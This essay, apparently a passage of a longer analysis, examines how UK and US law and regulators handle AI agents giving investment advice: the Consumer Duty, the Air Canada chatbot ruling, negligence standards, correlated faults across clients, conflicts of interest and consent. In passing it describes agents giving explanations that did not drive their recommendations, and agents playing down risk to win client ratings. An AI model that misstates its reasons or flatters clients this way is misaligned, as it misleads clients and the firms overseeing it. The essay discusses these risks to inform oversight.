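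In October, Daly told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). Examiners have reportedly begun asking firms how they train and supervise staff who use AI (InvestmentNews, *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training*, 2026). Those questions suit firms whose advisers use AI as a tool, but examiners would learn much less from them about a firm whose AI agent advises alone.

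### Why outcome rules survive better

The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, depends less on how anyone reached a decision. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help retail customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover products, value for money, and customers' understanding and support. Firms must also monitor customers' results, check whether some groups do worse than others, and put right harm they have caused. Customers can't sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

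If 30% of the clients who bought a fund don't know they could lose money, the FCA can discover this by asking them, whether a human or an agent sold the fund. An agent's diligence is harder to check because the usual signs of diligence mislead. A human who spends an hour on a client's file has probably thought about the client, but an agent can read the file in a second and write three pages of reasons that had no effect on its recommendation.

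The good faith requirement has a similar weakness. The FCA defines good faith as honesty, fair and open dealing, and acting consistently with customers' reasonable expectations. The people who run a firm can meet that standard without knowing that its AI agent is misleading clients. The rule on foreseeable harm would still apply, because it requires the firm to look for harm whatever its intentions.

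The Duty doesn't require firms to guarantee good results. The FCA judges a firm by what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm in the same business, so it still has to decide what counts as reasonable care. The results of pension advice can take decades to appear, so firms have to rely on earlier signs, such as whether clients understand what they bought. Mills lists outcome testing among the areas where AI adds risk, especially when models change quickly and decisions depend on a long chain of suppliers.

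### What "reasonable" is measured against

The best-known ruling on a firm's responsibility for a chatbot involves Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* describes how the chatbot suggested that he could travel first and claim the discount afterwards, but linked to a page with the opposite rule.

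In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it couldn't be liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) gives the damages as C$650.88, and the law firm Lerners puts the total award at C$812.02. Lerners adds that the tribunal didn't expect customers to check one part of a website against another.

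The tribunal was judging Air Canada's care in running its chatbot, but the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. In effect, the tribunal inferred carelessness from one false answer. That seems fair when the company has published the correct answer on its own website and could have tested the chatbot against it. The inference is much weaker for investment advice, because good advice can still lose money. The ruling also came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.

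A court that had more evidence would need something to compare the agent with. Suppose human advisers give unsuitable advice to 4% of clients, the brokerage's agent to 2%, and the best rival agent to 1%:

- Compared with a competent human, the agent does well on average. But negligence law judges each piece of advice, and a surgeon with an excellent record is still liable for one careless operation. The agent may also make mistakes that no competent human would, such as recommending a 30-year investment to a client aged 90.
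- Compared with the best rival agent, it does badly. Yet if the law required every firm to use the best model available, almost every firm would be negligent whenever a supplier released a better one.
- If the court examines the firm's choice to deploy the agent, the result depends on whether the firm tested the agent, limited its work and watched for problems. A 2% error rate might be acceptable for small savings accounts and careless for pension transfers.

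English law seems likely to focus on the decision to deploy an AI system. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a statement on how private law in England and Wales treats harm from AI. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Lavy, Munden and colleagues limited the statement to harm that nobody caused deliberately. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that professionals may be negligent if they fail to investigate an AI system, understand its limits, test it for the task or oversee it properly. The statement isn't binding, and CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes that the draft did not cover regulatory law.

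The Taskforce also thinks a professional can be negligent for not using AI. One of its examples is an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud across a very large number of similar transactions. Human professionals could therefore be compared with machines. Ryan Abbott, a law professor whom the drafters consulted, has argued for some years that this should happen once automation becomes safer than people.

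The Law Commission raises the possibility in *AI and the Law* that, if an AI system reads scans better than doctors do, a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong might be in breach of duty. The same could be true of an adviser who rejects an AI agent's recommendation and turns out to be wrong. Advisers would then have a reason to approve whatever the agent recommends, unless courts judged their reasons by what they knew at the time.

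Replacing an adviser with an agent can also make a firm harder to sue. If a human adviser is careless, the firm is vicariously liable as the employer, even if its own training and supervision were perfect. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system as such. A client who sues in negligence over the agent's advice would therefore have to prove that the firm itself was careless.

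Other law fills much of that gap. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that sells a service to a consumer must perform it with reasonable care and skill, and a court could treat the agent's advice as the firm's performance. Private clients can also sue a firm for breaking the FCA's suitability rules. Hospitals owe patients a further duty that they can't delegate, and Mills & Reeve report that an NHS trust would therefore remain liable for a defective diagnostic tool from an outside supplier. Such duties are mostly owed to people in someone else's care, so a brokerage's client probably couldn't rely on one.

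A claim against the model's developer is less likely to succeed. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable if its system does more without humans. But developers of general-purpose models usually won't be liable for harm they couldn't foresee, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. English negligence law also rarely compensates purely financial loss, such as a client's lost savings, unless the defendant took on responsibility to the claimant.

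An AI agent may also cause harm when nobody was careless. *AI and the Law* describes a hypothetical domestic robot that injures a baby after passing an enormous number of safety tests. Some harm was foreseeable, because "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". But if everyone took all reasonable precautions, nobody would be in breach of duty, and the family would recover nothing in negligence.

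### One fault and 100,000 clients

Suppose a brokerage with 100,000 clients can use either human advisers or an AI agent. The human advisers give unsuitable advice to 2% of clients each year, and their errors are independent of one another. The agent advises every client well unless a fault makes its advice unsuitable for all of them, which has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year. Each client who receives unsuitable advice loses £1,000, and the firm has £20 million for compensation.

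| | Human advisers | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clients harmed per year, on average | 2,000 | 500 |
| Clients harmed in an ordinary year | About 1,900 to 2,100 | 0 |
| Clients harmed in the worst year in 200 | About 2,100 | 100,000 |
| Average loss per year | £2 million | £500,000 |
| Average loss the firm can't pay | None | £400,000 |

On average, the agent causes a quarter as much harm as the human advisers, but it could still leave clients worse off after compensation. The human advisers cost clients £2 million a year, which the firm can easily repay. If the agent's fault occurs, clients lose £100 million and the firm can pay only £20 million. Multiplying the remaining £80 million by the 0.5% chance of the fault gives the £400,000 in the table. This assumes that every harmed client claims. If a fifth of the human advisers' victims never noticed the bad advice, their £400,000 of losses would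 also go uncompensated, and the two options would be equally bad on this measure.

A court or regulator that considers one client at a time would miss this danger. The expected loss per client is £20 a year with a human and £5 with the agent, so the agent looks four times safer. The agent's record doesn't reveal the danger either, because it has a 97.5% chance of five clean years in a row, and would still have a 77% chance if its annual risk of failure were ten times higher, at 5%.

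This also affects which precautions seem reasonable. Under a well-known American approach to negligence, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a precaution is required if it costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent. Suppose the brokerage could send each update to 2,000 clients first and wait two weeks before giving it to the rest, at a cost of £100,000 a year. That is far more than the £5 it would be expected to save one client, but less than the expected loss of £500,000 across all clients. If a fault were discovered within the two weeks, it would harm about as many people as the human advisers harm in a year.

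The brokerage could instead divide its clients between two unrelated models. The average harm would stay the same, but the chance of everyone being harmed in the same year would fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40,000. That calculation fails if both models learned the same mistake from similar data.

Human errors can be correlated too. British banks paid about £38 billion in compensation for mis-selling payment protection insurance, largely because thousands of staff had similar sales targets. But a bad sales culture spreads more slowly than a faulty software update, which can reach every client overnight.

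The problem grows when firms share a supplier. If ten similar brokerages used the same model, one fault could cost a million clients £1 billion. The UK has a compensation scheme for customers of failed firms, but it is funded by other firms, some of which would be facing the same claims. Mills therefore wants the FCA to build AI tools that look for market-wide patterns no single firm can see.

### Loyalty when the adviser wants nothing

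An adviser may study a client's affairs carefully and still recommend whichever fund pays the highest commission. Conflict-of-interest rules exist to control that temptation. Regulation Best Interest defines a conflict as an interest that might incline a firm or its staff, "consciously or unconsciously", to make a recommendation that isn't disinterested (FindLaw's *Regulation Best Interest*). The phrase, which goes back to a 1963 Supreme Court case, suits software well because nobody has to prove that the adviser knew about the bias.

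However, the interest must belong to the firm or to a natural person who works for it. Brokerages must mitigate conflicts that give their human staff an incentive to put themselves or the firm ahead of the customer. An AI agent receives no bonus, so if it replaces the adviser, there is no such incentive to mitigate. The firm may not put its own interests ahead of the customer's, but for many of its own conflicts, the specific conflict rules require only disclosure.

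Firms can build their own interests into software. In 2022 Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges over its robo-adviser, which kept part of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab's bank lent the cash out and kept most of the interest. The SEC alleged that Schwab told clients it used a disciplined method to set the amount of cash, but in fact based the amount on how much it wanted to earn. Existing law could deal with this because the conflict of interest was Schwab's.

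The law is less clear when nobody at the firm stands to gain. If a brokerage trains its agent to get high ratings from clients, the agent may learn to play down risk, because people like good news. The bias may also come from the supplier. Mills warns that whoever owns the AI layer between customers and financial firms may influence which products customers see. A supplier might take payments from a fund company, or have trained its model on a lot of that company's marketing. The agent might then favour the company's funds without the brokerage knowing or profiting. A brokerage that never checked for this may have failed to take due care, but it isn't obviously disloyal.

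In July 2023 the SEC proposed stricter rules for firms that use technology to predict or guide investors' behaviour. If a system put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise the effect. Disclosure would not have been enough, partly because the SEC doubted that investors could understand conflicts inside complex, fast-changing systems. Critics objected that the definition of technology was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. The proposal would not have covered the supplier's bias, because it defined conflicts by the interests of the firm and its staff.

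Bias is easier to measure in an agent than in a human. The brokerage could have its agent advise 10,000 invented clients, then repeat the test after changing only the commission on one fund. If that fund's share of recommendations rose from 10% to 14%, the commission would be affecting the advice, whatever reasons the agent gave. Swapping the names of two nearly identical funds would show whether the agent had learned to prefer a brand. A regulator could require these tests without deciding whether an agent can be loyal.

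### Consent to thousands of small decisions

Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker makes a recommendation, and it creates no continuing duty to monitor the account, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes. That suits a broker who calls with recommendations twice a year, but an agent managing a portfolio might make 4,000 small trades a year. At 30 seconds each, the client would spend about 33 hours approving them. If the client instead gives the agent unlimited discretion, the SEC will generally treat the brokerage as an investment adviser, with a continuing fiduciary duty.

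Under that duty, a client can agree in advance to what the adviser will and won't do. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* restates the conditions, though only for voting clients' shares. The adviser must make full and fair disclosure and get informed consent, which can be implicit in some circumstances. Implicit consent looks risky when an agent is trading, because a client who hasn't objected for a year may be content or may not have checked the trades.

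An agent's small decisions can also add up to a large one that the client never approved. Suppose a client has 40% of her savings in shares and allows the agent to move up to 1% of the portfolio in any one trade. After 40 such trades from bonds into shares, she has 80% in shares. Each trade was within the limit, but she never agreed to that much risk. A limit on the total would have protected her. Regulation Best Interest similarly requires that a series of recommended trades not be excessive when taken together, even if each would be acceptable alone.

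Informed consent also requires somebody to explain what will happen. *AI and the Law* notes that, in data protection, a person may be unable to give informed consent if nobody can explain how an AI system will use their data. Similarly, a brokerage can't predict its agent's 4,000 trades, but it can tell the client how much she could lose in a bad year, what the trading will cost and how to stop it. The Consumer Duty requires it to do so in a way customers are likely to understand.

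This matters more because people may delegate the decisions they are least able to check. Mills's research found that one in five UK adults are open to AI making financial decisions for them, with the strongest demand in complex or high-stakes areas such as debt, pensions and investments. A firm should probably ask for consent again when the agent's powers, costs or level of risk change, but not every week, because clients will then click "agree" without reading.

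AI could also make disclosure more useful. In February, Daly suggested letting investors put questions to AI agents trained on fund documents, while accepting that the SEC would have to work out how to supervise and classify the agents (Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026)). Classification would be difficult because an investor could ask the same agent for a fact, such as what a fund charges, and then ask whether the fund is right for them, which could easily lead to a recommendation.

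Many advisers don't yet tell clients that they use AI. In *RIAs flag AI risk in Form ADV more often than they admit*, the journalist Kiernan Green (2026) reports on a study of 388 brochures that American advisers give clients. Only 23.7% disclosed that the firm used AI, while 27.6% mentioned risks from it. Some of the other firms may not use AI, and some of the warnings may be about AI used by others, such as fraudsters.

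### After the fault

Suppose the rare fault happens, and an update makes the brokerage's agent treat all 100,000 clients as comfortable with heavy losses. Supervisors who favour existing rules would ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the firm released the update gradually. The FCA could also examine whether the responsible manager took reasonable steps. These rules give the firm good reasons to be careful, but they don't provide the missing £80 million.

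Strict liability would spare clients from having to prove carelessness, but its supporters would still need to add compulsory insurance or require firms to hold more capital as more clients depended on one model. A licensing authority could act earlier by limiting how many people a new version of a model may advise until it has a track record. The authority could also apply that limit across every firm that uses the model, which no single firm's manager can do.

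When an agent makes the same mistake with every client, the case for having a human approve each recommendation is stronger than the evidence on human review might suggest, because somebody has to catch the mistake only once. If reviewers each have a 5% chance of spotting it, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does so in the first 100 recommendations is over 99%. That chance would be much lower if they all trusted the agent for the same reason, and catching the mistake helps only if the firm can stop the agent quickly. Reviewers who catch only 5% of an agent's mistakes are still a poor safeguard against scattered errors.

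Regulators could learn which remedy they need by recording, for every incident, how many clients a single cause affected and how long the firm took to notice. They should collect the same figures for human advisers, whose mistakes also spread through bad training and sales targets. If agents' errors are small and scattered, ordinary negligence law can probably handle them one client at a time. If a few faults cause most of the harm, limits on new releases and money set aside for claims will matter more than the quality of any single recommendation.
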